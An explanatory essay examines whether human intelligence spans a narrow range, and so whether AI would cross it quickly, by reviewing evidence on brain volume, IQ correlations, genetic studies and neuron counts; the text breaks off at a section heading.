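# What differences between human brains imply about how fast AI crosses the human ability range

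## The claim that human intelligence spans a narrow range

The narrow-range claim holds that the human range, the span of ability from the least able people to the most able on one task or overall, is small compared with the distance AI must travel to reach it, so AI will cross it quickly. Forecasters who accept the claim expect little time between the first AI that thinks about as well as a dull person and the first that thinks as well as a great scientist. Those who reject it expect years or decades of AI that is better than some people and worse than others. A fast crossing would give governments, employers and safety researchers almost no warning, while a slow one would let them watch mediocre AI at work and adjust before anything stronger arrives.

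The claim usually comes with a picture, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for early writing on the dangers of advanced AI, described in a 2008 blog post, *My Childhood Role Model*. The post contains three drawings of a horizontal line, and the argument rests on the first two. The first shows intelligence as people meet it in everyday life, with "Village Idiot" at the left end and "Einstein" at the right. The second has marks for a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein, all close together near the left end, and the rest of the line is blank. Yudkowsky puts the last two marks so close together because he considers the distance between them "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein has at most some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky compares to engine tweaks. The third drawing has seven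 marks, from a mouse to Einstein, spread evenly along the line. Some academics seem to use this scale, according to Carl Shulman, another writer on AI.

Yudkowsky recalls that when he showed the second drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky put this down to a cultural gap, because he had grown up on science fiction about computers the size of planets. A simpler explanation is that the two had different quantities in mind, since the line has no units.

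### Room above Einstein, and speed on the way to him

People have drawn two different lessons from the second line. One, which most of the 2008 post argues for, is that there is a vast amount of room above Einstein. Yudkowsky's evidence is that the brain copes badly with work it did not evolve to do. A person needs full concentration, and trillions of firing synapses, to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a technical report on how fast AI might improve itself, adds that nobody knows of a reason why building intelligence should become sharply harder just past the human level.

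The other lesson is that AI will need little effort or time to get from the village idiot to Einstein. The 2008 post gives no timeline, but many readers added one. Scott Alexander gave the boldest version in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on the blog Slate Star Codex. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimp in 2030, Alexander wrote, then for all anyone knows it could match an average person on January 1st, 2040 and Einstein on January 2nd. Alexander had once found this argument very convincing but was by then having doubts. Readers had some basis for adding a timeline, since Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein.

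Whether AI could far surpass Einstein and whether it would cross the human range quickly are separate questions. AI could have endless room to improve beyond Einstein and still need forty years of hard engineering to get from the village idiot to him. It could also cover that range in a week and reach a limit just above Einstein. Differences between living people are evidence about how quickly AI would cross the range, but very little evidence about how far past the best of them a machine could go.

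The narrow-range claim is often mixed up with a separate dispute over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated that question in late 2008, in a series of blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In that scenario, the AI advances quickly by redesigning itself. The narrow-range claim does not depend on self-improvement, because if the human range is narrow, engineers making ordinary progress will also take AI across it quickly.

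### Four meanings of width

Most of the disagreement about speed is over what the horizontal line measures. Anna Salamon raised this problem in a comment when the post first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias. She proposed two scales, one for how much design effort it takes to build a given intelligence and one for how much that intelligence can accomplish. It seemed obvious to her that the gap between chimps and humans is immensely larger than the gaps between humans on the effort scale, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve, but this seemed less obvious on the accomplishment scale.

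Yudkowsky replied "Fair point," but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as the commenters thought. He also objected to plotting accomplishments at all. If two clones of Einstein had the same education, and one was shut in an asylum while the other did physics, a scale of achievements would put them far apart even though their minds were the same. Yudkowsky reasonably wanted to plot what generates the achievements, but that is much harder to measure.

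AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, draws nearly the same distinction in *The range of human intelligence*. It separates performance from development effort, which it defines as the difficulty of building a machine with a given level of intelligence. Its researchers think that people's brains are extremely similar but their performance varies widely. They conclude that this variation reveals little about the pace of AI until its source is known.

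Performance and effort are not quite enough, because much of the evidence concerns brains or dates. "Width" can mean any of four things:

- **Distance in performance** is how much better one person does than another on some task. In the AI Impacts figures, the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.
- **Distance in development effort** is how much more work, money and computation a machine at the higher level takes to build.
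- **Distance in brain anatomy** is how much two brains differ physically, for example in size, number of cells or wiring.
- **Distance in calendar time** is the crossing time: the years AI takes to go from weak human to best human performance on a task.

A range can be narrow by one measure and wide by another. Runners' bodies have nearly the same design, for example, but their performance differs widely. Effort and calendar time can also differ when budgets change, because a laboratory that doubles its spending gets through the same amount of work sooner.

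The calendar time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on when the count starts. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed the best human players of chess and Go after some hours of playing against itself, which suggests a crossing time of hours. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects that method and counts from when the first artificial system of any kind reached a minimal human level, which for chess and Go was decades before AlphaZero. The post allows that the jump during self-play may be the better guide to how fast a future, more general system would move. The right starting point depends on whether the question is about the whole field or a single system in training.

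### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky did not set out the argument for speed as a series of steps, but it needs something like these:

1. Human brains differ little from one another physically.
2. Those small physical differences produce the differences in ability between people.
3. AI's ability responds to its resources in a similar way, so a small addition to the machine does what a small addition to the brain does.

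According to this argument, human brains differ little in anatomy, so people differ little in performance, so AI will need little effort and time to cross the human range. Each of these inferences can fail.

**Human brains differ little.** The evidence comes from brain scans, cell counts and genetics. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, adds a theoretical argument. If a complex organ needs ten genes to work, and half the population carries each gene independently of the others, only 1 in 1,024 people will have a working organ. Natural selection cannot build complex machinery that so few members of a species have, so complex machinery must be nearly universal. In Yudkowsky's example, one robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings.

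This argument is a good reason to think that all healthy people have the same mental equipment, but it does not show that differences in the size or condition of that equipment have small effects. The 2008 post's list of shared brain parts is even weaker evidence. One commenter pointed out that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the same reasoning would put mice close to Einstein in intelligence.

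"Little" therefore needs a number. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation (SD). In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. If the men of a town have an average height of 176 cm and an SD of 7 cm, about two thirds of them are between 169 and 183 cm tall. The SD is then 4% of the average, which is a fair measure of how alike the men are. Researchers can make the same calculation for brain volume (measured by scanning living people) or the number of nerve cells, and compare the result with the gap between humans and chimps.

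**Small physical differences produce the differences in ability.** Testing this requires a measure of ability, and the most common is IQ. Testers scale the scores so that the population average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points. About one person in 44 scores above 130, which is two standard deviations above average. IQ only shows where someone stands relative to other people. The scale has no true zero, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70, and the percentage calculation used for height does not work here. IQ alone therefore cannot show whether the human range is wide or narrow. That requires tasks with natural units, such as errors made or problems solved per hour.

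IQ tests are useful because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as psychologists have repeatedly found. Someone with a large vocabulary, for instance, will probably also be better than average at rotating shapes in the head. The general factor, or g, captures this tendency statistically. Because psychologists compute g from differences between people, it leaves out abilities that everyone shares. Nearly everyone learns to talk, so the bare ability to talk contributes almost nothing to g, although no chimp can do it. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky compared g to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". The comparison explains why a large difference in g might be a small difference in intelligence as such, but it isn't evidence that the differences are in fact that small, which is the point in dispute.

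Studies usually report the link between brains and scores as a correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how closely two measures move together. Yudkowsky's 2013 report gives a correlation of around 0.3 between brain size and IQ. Squaring this gives the share of variance the two have in common, about 9%. Someone whose brain is one SD larger than average would on average score 0.3 SD above the mean, or an IQ of about 104.5. Yudkowsky notes that even this may overstate the effect of size, since good childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could increase both brain size and IQ.

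This leaves about 91% of the variance in scores unexplained by size. The same report uses the mathematician John von Neumann as its example of extreme ability. He did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size, yet his scientific output was far more than twice the average. Yudkowsky concludes that factors other than size can greatly raise scientific productivity. This fits the narrow-range claim, since a small physical difference apparently had a large effect. But it also creates a difficulty for the claim, because if the important differences do not show up in brain size, nobody can yet say what small addition engineers should make to a machine.

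Some of the variation may not be physical in the relevant sense. A commenter on the 2008 post argued that the best reasoners owe much of their lead to practising, for hours a day, methods of thought that their culture developed over a long time. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has suggested that people differ mainly because random mutations have damaged a shared design. If so, their differences reveal little about how hard it is to improve on that design.

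**AI's ability responds to its resources in a similar way.** Forecasters measure AI's resources in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The most important resource in these forecasts is effective compute, the amount of training computation an older algorithm would have needed to reach the same performance. If a laboratory uses ten times as much computation as before and also switches to an algorithm that needs a third as much computation for the same result, effective compute rises thirtyfold, or about one and a half orders of magnitude.

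These units let us calculate how long AI would take to cross the human range. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. If the whole human range is worth one doubling of effective compute, AI crosses it in under four months. If it is worth four orders of magnitude, the crossing takes four years. Three kinds of evidence bear on which is closer to the truth: estimates that convert brain size into computing power, the record of how long AI has taken on particular tasks, and how evenly its skills advance. If AI is far above human level on some tasks while below it on others, there may be no single date on which it crosses the human range.

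Units also matter because a gap can be large as a ratio and small as a difference. In Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander illustrates this with the encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (5 times versus 3 times), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (5 points versus 2). Alexander did not know which to prefer. When a resource grows by a roughly constant factor each year, as in the arithmetic above, ratios are the more natural way to compare amounts of that resource, but performance may follow some other rule.

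Alexander also tried drawing the opposite picture, in which the human range is wide. On his imaginary "Zoological IQ" scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that gained points at a steady rate and matched the chimp after five years would match the village idiot after twelve and a half years and Einstein after fifty, so it would spend three quarters of that time inside the human range. Alexander made these numbers up without measurements to support them, and Yudkowsky's lines have no numbers on them.

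## Brain volume and test scores: what scans show

Brain scans supply some of the numbers that Yudkowsky's lines lack. The largest set comes from UK Biobank, a British health study with about 500,000 volunteers, tens of thousands of whom have had a brain scan. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) reports an average brain volume of 1,168 cubic centimetres (cm³) among 20,327 people, with a standard deviation of 111 cm³. This volume includes grey and white matter but not cerebrospinal fluid.

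The standard deviation is therefore 9.5% of the average. People's brains are rather alike in size compared with men's heights, which typically have a standard deviation of 4%, because a man who was 4% bigger in every direction would have about 12% more volume. Some of the spread in brain volume is also due to the difference between the sexes. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* lists average UK Biobank volumes of 1,187 cm³ for men and 1,073 cm³ for women, with standard deviations of 98 and 83, so the spread within one sex is about 8% of the average.

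Someone three SD below the overall average would have a brain of 835 cm³, and someone three SD above it would have one of 1,501 cm³. About one person in 740 lies beyond each of those marks, so nearly everyone's brain volume falls within a range of less than a factor of two, or about a quarter of an order of magnitude. Cox and colleagues left out people with neurological illness and any measurement more than four SD from the average, so these figures don't cover disorders that cause a very small brain. The first step of the narrow-range argument is therefore sound as far as brain size goes.

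### How closely size and scores go together

The second step, that small physical differences produce the differences in ability, is harder to test. For a long time, researchers relied on measurements of the outside of people's heads and often had to use success in education in place of a test score. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) let them measure the brain of a living person, who could then take an intelligence test.

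In the first report of this kind, in 1991, brain volume and IQ had a correlation of 0.51 among 20 young men, which means that they shared about a quarter of their variance. Among 20 young women, the correlation was 0.33. With only 20 people, the margin of error around 0.51 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so the result is consistent with almost any positive correlation.

Because of small studies like this, researchers do meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies and give more weight to the precise ones. The four on this question disagree. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) wrote the latest and largest, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, partly to find out why. The table compares the four with the single large sample of Cox and colleagues.

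| Estimate | People | Correlation of volume and IQ |
|---|---|---|
| McDaniel's meta-analysis, 2005 | 1,530, all healthy | 0.33 |
| First meta-analysis by Pietschnig's group, 2015 | more than 8,000, healthy people and patients | 0.24 |
| Gignac and Bates's reanalysis, 2017 | 1,758, all healthy adults | 0.31 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022 | over 26,000 in 194 samples, healthy people and patients | 0.24 in the healthy samples |
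| Cox and colleagues, 2019 | 18,426 from UK Biobank | 0.276 |

Gignac and Bates also argued that the true figure for a really good intelligence test is about 0.40.

For the 2022 paper, Pietschnig and colleagues added new studies and listed the choices that a reasonable researcher might make, such as whether to include children or patients, which tests to accept and which formula to use to average the results. They calculated the correlation for each of the 432 combinations of these choices. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and most were in the 0.20s. The extreme values tended to come from small subsets of the data and so had wide margins of error.

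### Why the estimates differ

Test quality matters most when the question is how brain volume relates to ability rather than to scores. Short tests are noisy, and noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. In healthy samples with excellent tests, meaning tests that measure the general factor well, Pietschnig and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.31. With good tests it was 0.19. Three samples from one 2019 paper show the same pattern. Among 596 people aged 45 who took a full version of the Wechsler scale, a long battery of varied tasks, the correlation was 0.35. In two groups of people in their early twenties who took short tests, it was 0.12 and 0.16. Against the trend, the seven samples with the weakest tests averaged 0.33, but they contained only 563 people and the margin of error ran from 0.16 to 0.47.

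UK Biobank offers a cleaner comparison, because the scanners and the type of volunteer stayed the same while the tests improved. At first the study had only one usable reasoning test at the scanning visit, with 13 questions in two minutes. Two analyses using that test found correlations with brain volume of 0.177 and 0.19. Cox and colleagues then had three more tests: completing patterns, matching symbols to digits against the clock, and joining numbers and letters in alternating order. They calculated a general factor from what the four tests had in common, which removes much of the noise specific to each one. The correlation rose to 0.276, with a margin of error from 0.252 to 0.300.

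Statistical corrections account for some of the gap as well. Many studies recruit groups that vary less than the whole population, such as university students, and this weakens the correlation. The 2005 and 2017 analyses adjusted for this, but the 2015 one did not. When Pietschnig and colleagues made the same adjustment to their healthy samples, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.29, still below the earlier results.

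Selective reporting has the opposite effect and raises the average, because researchers are more likely to publish strong correlations. Published results in healthy people averaged 0.25 and unpublished ones 0.21. In a direct comparison this difference could be chance, but it held up when Pietschnig and colleagues also accounted for test quality and date. They ran several checks for this kind of bias. Two suggested that studies with weak results were missing and lowered the estimate to 0.20 or 0.21, while others found no problem. Their own procedure lowered the average slightly, because they entered a zero when a paper reported only that a correlation was not significant and its researchers did not reply to a request for the figure. This happened in 30 of 454 cases.

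Finally, the correlation reported in healthy samples has fallen by about 0.05 per decade of publication. Such declines are common in psychology, because the first studies of a question tend to be small, small studies produce more extreme results, and the striking results get the attention.

Pietschnig and colleagues conclude that the correlation of 0.24 is inflated and should count as an upper limit. That seems too strong if the subject is ability rather than performance on whichever test a study used. Cox and colleagues found 0.276 with only four short tests, and selective publication can hardly explain their result because they registered their plan in advance and analysed one large sample. Their result also makes the figure of 0.40 look too high. A value between 0.24 and 0.30 is a fair summary, which means brain size shares 6% to 9% of its variance with ability. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021)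 likewise place the UK Biobank result about halfway between the 2015 and 2017 estimates in their review, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. Yudkowsky's 0.3 was a little high but good enough for his purpose.

Other measurements from the same scans add little. In *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025) studied the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, in 11,289 UK Biobank participants. Its total area explained 2.7% of the variance in scores on the two-minute reasoning test, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16, which is similar to the early results for volume with that test. Its thickness hardly mattered. The best single region, a part of the frontal lobe used for planning and for holding things in mind, explained 2.8%, barely more than the total area did.

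Cox and colleagues also put grey matter, white matter, visible damage and two measures of the fine structure of the white matter into one model. Together these explained 5.4% of the variance in ability among people up to 63 years old and 13.6% among older people. In the younger group, that was no better than total volume alone. The figure is probably higher for older people largely because ageing damages some brains much more than others. So most of what separates an average 40-year-old from a brilliant one does not show up in a structural scan.

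### Correlation and slope

The correlation between brain volume and test scores depends on how much brains vary in size as well as on how much difference extra volume makes, so it cannot show that brain size barely matters.

The correlation measures how much of the spread between people goes with size. The slope is the number of IQ points that go with a given amount of extra volume. The two are connected by a simple formula:

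correlation = slope × (SD of volume ÷ SD of IQ)

Given a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, and standard deviations of 9.5% for volume and 15 points for IQ, each additional 1% of volume is associated with about 0.4 more IQ points (0.24 × 15 ÷ 9.5).

Suppose brain sizes in some country had an SD of only 1% and each extra 1% of volume brought 4 IQ points. The correlation there would be 4 × 1 ÷ 15, or 0.27, about what Cox and colleagues found in Britain. A researcher who looked only at correlations would think the two countries alike, although each extra 1% of volume would bring ten times as many IQ points as in Britain. If the slope were instead the British 0.4 points per 1% and brain sizes had an SD of 2%, the correlation would drop to about 0.05 and most studies would find nothing.

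The third step of the narrow-range claim is that a small addition to the machine does what a small addition to the brain does. The claim therefore depends on the slope, which is how much a small addition to the brain increases ability, and not on how well brain size predicts scores in a population.

An example in the paper by Pietschnig and colleagues shows how easily the share of variance explained by brain size gets confused with the effect of a larger brain. For two people 10 IQ points apart, they attribute 2.4 points of the gap to brain size if size explains 16% of the variance, and 0.9 points if it explains 6%. Those are 16% and 6% of the 15-point standard deviation. For a 10-point gap, the figures should be 1.6 and 0.6. Either way, the calculation correctly finds that size is a minor cause of the gap, but it doesn't estimate how much a larger brain would change a score. Based on the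 slope relating scores to brain volume, someone with a 10% bigger brain would on average score about 4 points more.

The most extreme comparison the data allow is between two people whose brain volumes are six standard deviations apart, at 835 cm³ and 1,501 cm³. At a correlation of 0.24, each standard deviation of volume goes with 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 IQ points, so the expected gap between them is about 22 points. People with the smaller brain would average 89 and people with the larger one 111.

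Individual scores vary widely around those averages. Among people with exactly the same brain volume, IQ would still have an SD of about 14.6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. When one person's brain is much smaller than another's, the person with the smaller brain would still have the higher score in about one pair out of seven. If two people's brains differ by one SD, a more ordinary gap, the person with the larger brain has the higher score only about 57 times in 100.

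Twenty-two points is a noticeable difference, about one and a half standard deviations of ability. But people who are equally rare on the IQ scale, three SD below and above the average, score 55 and 145, a gap of 90 points. Going from a very small brain to a very large one therefore covers about a quarter of the distance between a very low and a very high score. This weakens the simplest version of the narrow-range claim, in which great thinkers just have slightly larger brains than everyone else, because a slightly larger brain brings only a slightly higher IQ. Anyone still arguing for a narrow range has to find another small physical difference that explains the rest of the gap.

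The slope is uncertain. The lowest and highest correlations that Pietschnig and colleagues obtained would give 0.16 and 0.58 points per 1% of brain volume. Cox and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, so their correlation of 0.276 should be paired with the 8% spread within one sex, which gives about 0.5 points. These estimates also assume a linear relationship. Very few people are near the ends of the range, so nobody knows whether an extra 1% corresponds to the same difference in score at 1,500 cm³ as at 1,100 cm³. Whether any such slope holds for machines is a separate question.

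### Whether size causes the difference

A population survey measures how brain size and test scores vary together. An argument about adding resources to a brain or a machine requires a causal slope, which shows how ability changes with size when other things stay the same. Yudkowsky pointed out that good childhood nutrition could separately enlarge the brain and raise test scores. In *Bigger Brains Are Smarter, But Not By Much*, a report on a large study led by Gideon Nave and Philipp Koellinger, Neuroscience News noted that many earlier researchers had ignored height and social position, both of which could produce a misleading correlation.

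Marriage patterns can also produce a correlation between two traits when neither affects the other. If clever people tend to marry tall people, their children will tend to inherit genes for both, and after some generations height and intelligence will be correlated in the population. Intelligence and head size could be correlated for the same reason.

Comparing siblings removes much of the influence of family wealth and marriage patterns. Siblings grow up in the same home, usually with the same income and food. Each also inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so a gene for a large brain and an unrelated gene for high IQ elsewhere in the genome get separated about as often as they stay together. If the link between brain size and ability came only from marriage patterns or family wealth, the sibling with the larger brain would, on average, score no better than the other.

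Early within-family studies had fewer than 100 people and found no link between brain volume and test scores. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples. Among 1,022 people in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study, the within-family correlation between brain volume and general ability was 0.18. Among 2,698 people in a Minnesota study of twins and families, which had only head circumference, the correlation was 0.19. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, so they are best compared with the 0.276 from Cox and colleagues rather than the raw 0.24. The within-family correlation is about a third smaller. Differences between families therefore probably explain some of the link in the population, but most of the link remains within families.

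Even among siblings, one may have had an illness or a difficult birth that affected both the brain and later test scores. To get around this, Lee and colleagues turned to genetic data, and Lee and Morris (2025) explain the reasoning in a review of genetic research on intelligence. Geneticists scan the DNA of very large numbers of people for places where a small variation goes with a trait, such as a slightly larger brain. If brain size affects intelligence, any variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ a little. But many variants could raise IQ without changing brain size, for instance by improving the connections between nerve cells.

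The results fit this lopsided pattern. All 24 variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction as volume. A fair coin comes up heads 24 times in a row about once in 17 million tries. Of the 243 variants most clearly linked to intelligence, only 151 (62%) affected brain volume in the same direction, which is somewhat better than chance. Lee and colleagues had earlier found a similar asymmetry with a different method and sample, using years of education in place of intelligence.

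The evidence has since become less clear. The 24 variants come from *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020), which combined brain data from 47,316 people with intelligence data from 269,867. The paper used the same variants to estimate the effect in each direction by Mendelian randomization. This method treats the genes a person happens to inherit as a natural experiment. To estimate the effect of brain size on intelligence, for example, it divides a variant's effect on IQ by its effect on brain size. The two estimates were nearly symmetrical, at 0.154 for the effect of size on intelligence and 0.139 for the reverse. Chou and colleagues did the same for cortical area and found 0.13 for the effect of area on intelligence and 0.31 for the reverse, with a very wide margin of error on the second number.

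Intelligence might enlarge the brain if people who score well spend longer in education or use their brains differently, and this changes the tissue. A more mundane explanation is that the method fails. It assumes that a variant affects IQ only through brain size, and Jansen and colleagues warn that this may not hold. Genes seldom have only one effect. A variant that speeds up cell growth in the womb could affect both the size of the brain and the quality of its wiring, and the calculation would then attribute the wiring's effect to size. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* also found that larger total brain volume led to higher cognitive ability, but the estimates from individual variants differed far more than chance would allow, as one would expect if some variants act in several ways.

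General bodily growth is unlikely to explain the link between brain volume and test scores. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* reports that genes predicting a larger head in infancy were associated with higher scores on intelligence tests, while genes predicting a heavier or longer baby were not.

Lee and Morris call the effect of brain volume on intelligence "probably causal", which seems about right if "volume" includes whatever usually comes with it. They admit that the perfect 24 out of 24 result weakens as geneticists add variants from larger studies. They favor the explanation that volume stands in for something else, possibly the number of nerve cells in certain critical regions.

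The causal effect of brain volume on IQ is probably smaller than the association in the survey data. The sibling result of 0.18 equals 2.7 IQ points per SD of volume. The 0.154 from Jansen and colleagues equals 2.3, assuming it is in standard deviations, as such estimates usually are. These estimates lower the slope from 0.4 to between 0.2 and 0.3 IQ points per 1% of volume, and the gap between the two extreme brains from 22 points to around 15.

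### The difference between men and women

Men have much larger brains than women but are not noticeably more intelligent, which is the hardest fact to explain if larger volume itself makes people more intelligent. In the UK Biobank figures above, men's brains are 11% larger. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that puts the difference at 1.41 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen woman would have a larger brain than a randomly chosen man only about one time in six.

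At 0.4 IQ points per 1% of brain volume, men's larger brains would lead them to score four or five points higher on average. Deary and colleagues summarise the research as showing very small or no sex differences in mean intelligence. The gap varies with the test. On the two-minute reasoning test, Chou and colleagues found that men answered 6.94 questions correctly on average and women 6.71. That gap of 0.23 is roughly two thirds of the 0.37 or so implied by their slope for cortical area. Across broader sets of tests, even that gap mostly disappears.

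Cox and colleagues estimated that brain volume and test scores correlate at 0.260 among women and 0.214 among men, a difference within the margin of error. Within each sex, people with larger brains tend to score somewhat higher, but this relationship does not hold when comparing women with men.

Deary and colleagues suggest that other aspects of the brain's structure, function and connections make up for the difference in size. This is plausible, though nobody has yet identified which ones do. Cortical thickness seems to contribute little. *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain* (Ritchie, Cox and colleagues, 2018) compared 2,750 women and 2,466 men from UK Biobank and found that women have a thicker cortex on average, but Chou and colleagues found that thickness hardly affects scores. Women's cortex was 0.27 SD thicker in that second sample, which by the study's slope would be worth less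 than a fiftieth of one question.

Body size may be the better explanation. Chou and colleagues attribute the difference in cortical area to men's generally larger bodies. If some of the extra tissue comes with running a bigger body and contributes nothing to reasoning, then how much a given percentage of extra volume adds to reasoning depends on why the volume is there. Height can't be the full explanation, since Ritchie and colleagues still found differences between men and women in particular regions after adjusting for height and total brain size.

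For the narrow-range claim, the comparison between the sexes is a reason not to treat the slope as a law about brain tissue. An 11% increase in brain size can come with a few IQ points among people of the same sex, but with next to none between women and men. This fits what Lee and Morris suggest, that volume is a stand-in for some other quantity. That quantity would have to rise with brain size among men and among women yet be about equal in the two sexes, unless something else offsets its effect. The leading candidate is the number of nerve cells, which an ordinary MRI scan cannot count.

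## Neuron counts within and between species

To count neurons, or nerve cells, researchers have to slice up or dissolve a brain after death. The largest series cover about a hundred people each, few of whom had intelligence test scores on record, whereas Cox and colleagues analysed scans of 20,000 people. Most counts cover only the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up nearly all of the human cortex and handles most reasoning and language.

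### Two ways to count

The older method, stereology, estimates a total from small samples. Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), in *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, applied it to 94 brains from the general Danish population. According to *Neuronal density in the neocortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, they set each hemisphere in agar, a stiff jelly, and cut it crosswise every 7 mm. The total area of cortex on the cut faces, multiplied by 7 mm, gives the volume of the cortex.

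Researchers then put thin samples under a microscope and count the neurons in small boxes of known size. They focus slowly down through the tissue in each box and count each cell once, at the depth where it first comes into view, a method called the disector. Simply counting every cell visible in a slice would overcount large cells, because a slice is more likely to hit a large cell than a small one. Multiplying the neurons per cubic centimetre by the volume of the cortex gives the total.

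*Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) lists volumes for the four lobes that add up to 514 cm³ in men and 437 cm³ in women. At the BioNumbers density of 44 million neurons per cm³, those volumes would contain 22.6 billion and 19.2 billion neurons, close to Pakkenberg and Gundersen's averages of 23 and 19 billion.

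The main weakness is that tissue shrinks during preparation. If a block loses a tenth of its volume before anyone measures its neuron density, and nobody corrects for the shrinkage, the estimated neuron count comes out 11% too high.

The newer method turns the cortex into a liquid. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced it in 2005 under the name isotropic fractionator. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, used it on 43 brains from people aged 25 to 87 without any sign of mental decline:

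1. They kept the left hemisphere in a preservative for about a day and a half, cut it into lobes and separated the grey matter from the white.
2. A machine ground each piece in a detergent solution until the cell membranes had burst and only the nuclei were left floating.
3. They kept the liquid moving so that the nuclei stayed evenly spread, took tiny drops of it, stained the DNA and counted the glowing nuclei under a microscope. A brain cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei per drop, scaled up to the whole volume of liquid, is the number of cells.
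4. They added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei per sample to see what share belonged to neurons.
5. They doubled the result to allow for the right hemisphere.

This method is quick and makes no assumptions about the shape of cells, but it destroys all information about where each cell was. The neuron count also depends on the marker used to identify neurons, NeuN. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that some types of neuron lack NeuN, although Castro-Fonseca and colleagues know of no exception in the adult cortex.

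### How much healthy people differ

*The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) collects four series of counts: the two above, one that Haug made with stereology, and one that Azevedo's group made with the newer method on four men.

| Series | Method | People | Lowest to highest (billions) | Average (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haug | Slices | 111 | 10–25 | 16.5 |
| Pakkenberg and Gundersen | Slices | 94 | 14.7–32 | 21 |
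| Azevedo's group | Dissolving | 4 | not listed | 16.3 |
| Castro-Fonseca and colleagues | Dissolving | 43 | 7.2–14.4 | 10.2 |

In each of the three larger series, the person with the most neurons had two to two and a half times as many as the person with the fewest. The standard deviation (SD) among the 43 brains was 1.7 billion, or 17% of the average. The Danish range implies about the same figure, since the highest and lowest of 94 people should lie about five SD apart. Neuron counts seem to vary nearly twice as much as brain volume, which has an SD of 9.5%. But some of this variation must be error. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues accepted a liquid as well mixed when repeated counts varied by less than 15%, and they doubled the left hemisphere's count, which also doubled any error in it. The true spread is probably smaller than 17%, but nobody knows by how much.

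Across studies, the highest average neuron count is twice the lowest, about as big a gap as the one between the highest and lowest individuals in a single series. Chance could hardly move the average of dozens of people that far, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Part of it arises because studies count different things. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues left out the inner part of the temporal lobe, and they give the figure for Azevedo's four men as 12.4 billion when only grey matter is counted. Reviews also differ on Haug's average. Pittella's table lists 16.5 billion from 111 people, but Castro-Fonseca and colleagues cite about 13 billion from 81.

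The best-known figure, 86 billion neurons for the whole brain, comes from the same four men. Goriely calculated that, with a sample of only four, the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Five elderly women whose brains went through the same procedure a few years later averaged 67 billion, with a margin of error from 61 to 73 billion, so the two ranges meet only at 73 billion. Comparisons between people are safest within a single laboratory, where all the counts at least have the same bias.

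Equal neuron counts would explain why men and women have the same average IQ although men's brains are larger. In the Danish series, however, women had 16% fewer neurons. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found 10.3 billion in men and 10.0 billion in women, a difference well within chance, although the men's brains were 15% heavier. That would solve the puzzle, but their series included only 11 women. Jarrett (2017), in *"Significant loss of neurons is a normal part of ageing"*, an article about mistaken beliefs such as the one in its title, summarises a review by Christopher von Bartheld. He combined four studies covering 80 male and 73 female brains and got 23.7 billion neurons for men and 19.8 billion for women. Von Bartheld thought a real difference likely but not proved. If it is real, neuron number, like brain volume, does not explain why men and women have the same average IQ.

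### Neuron number and IQ

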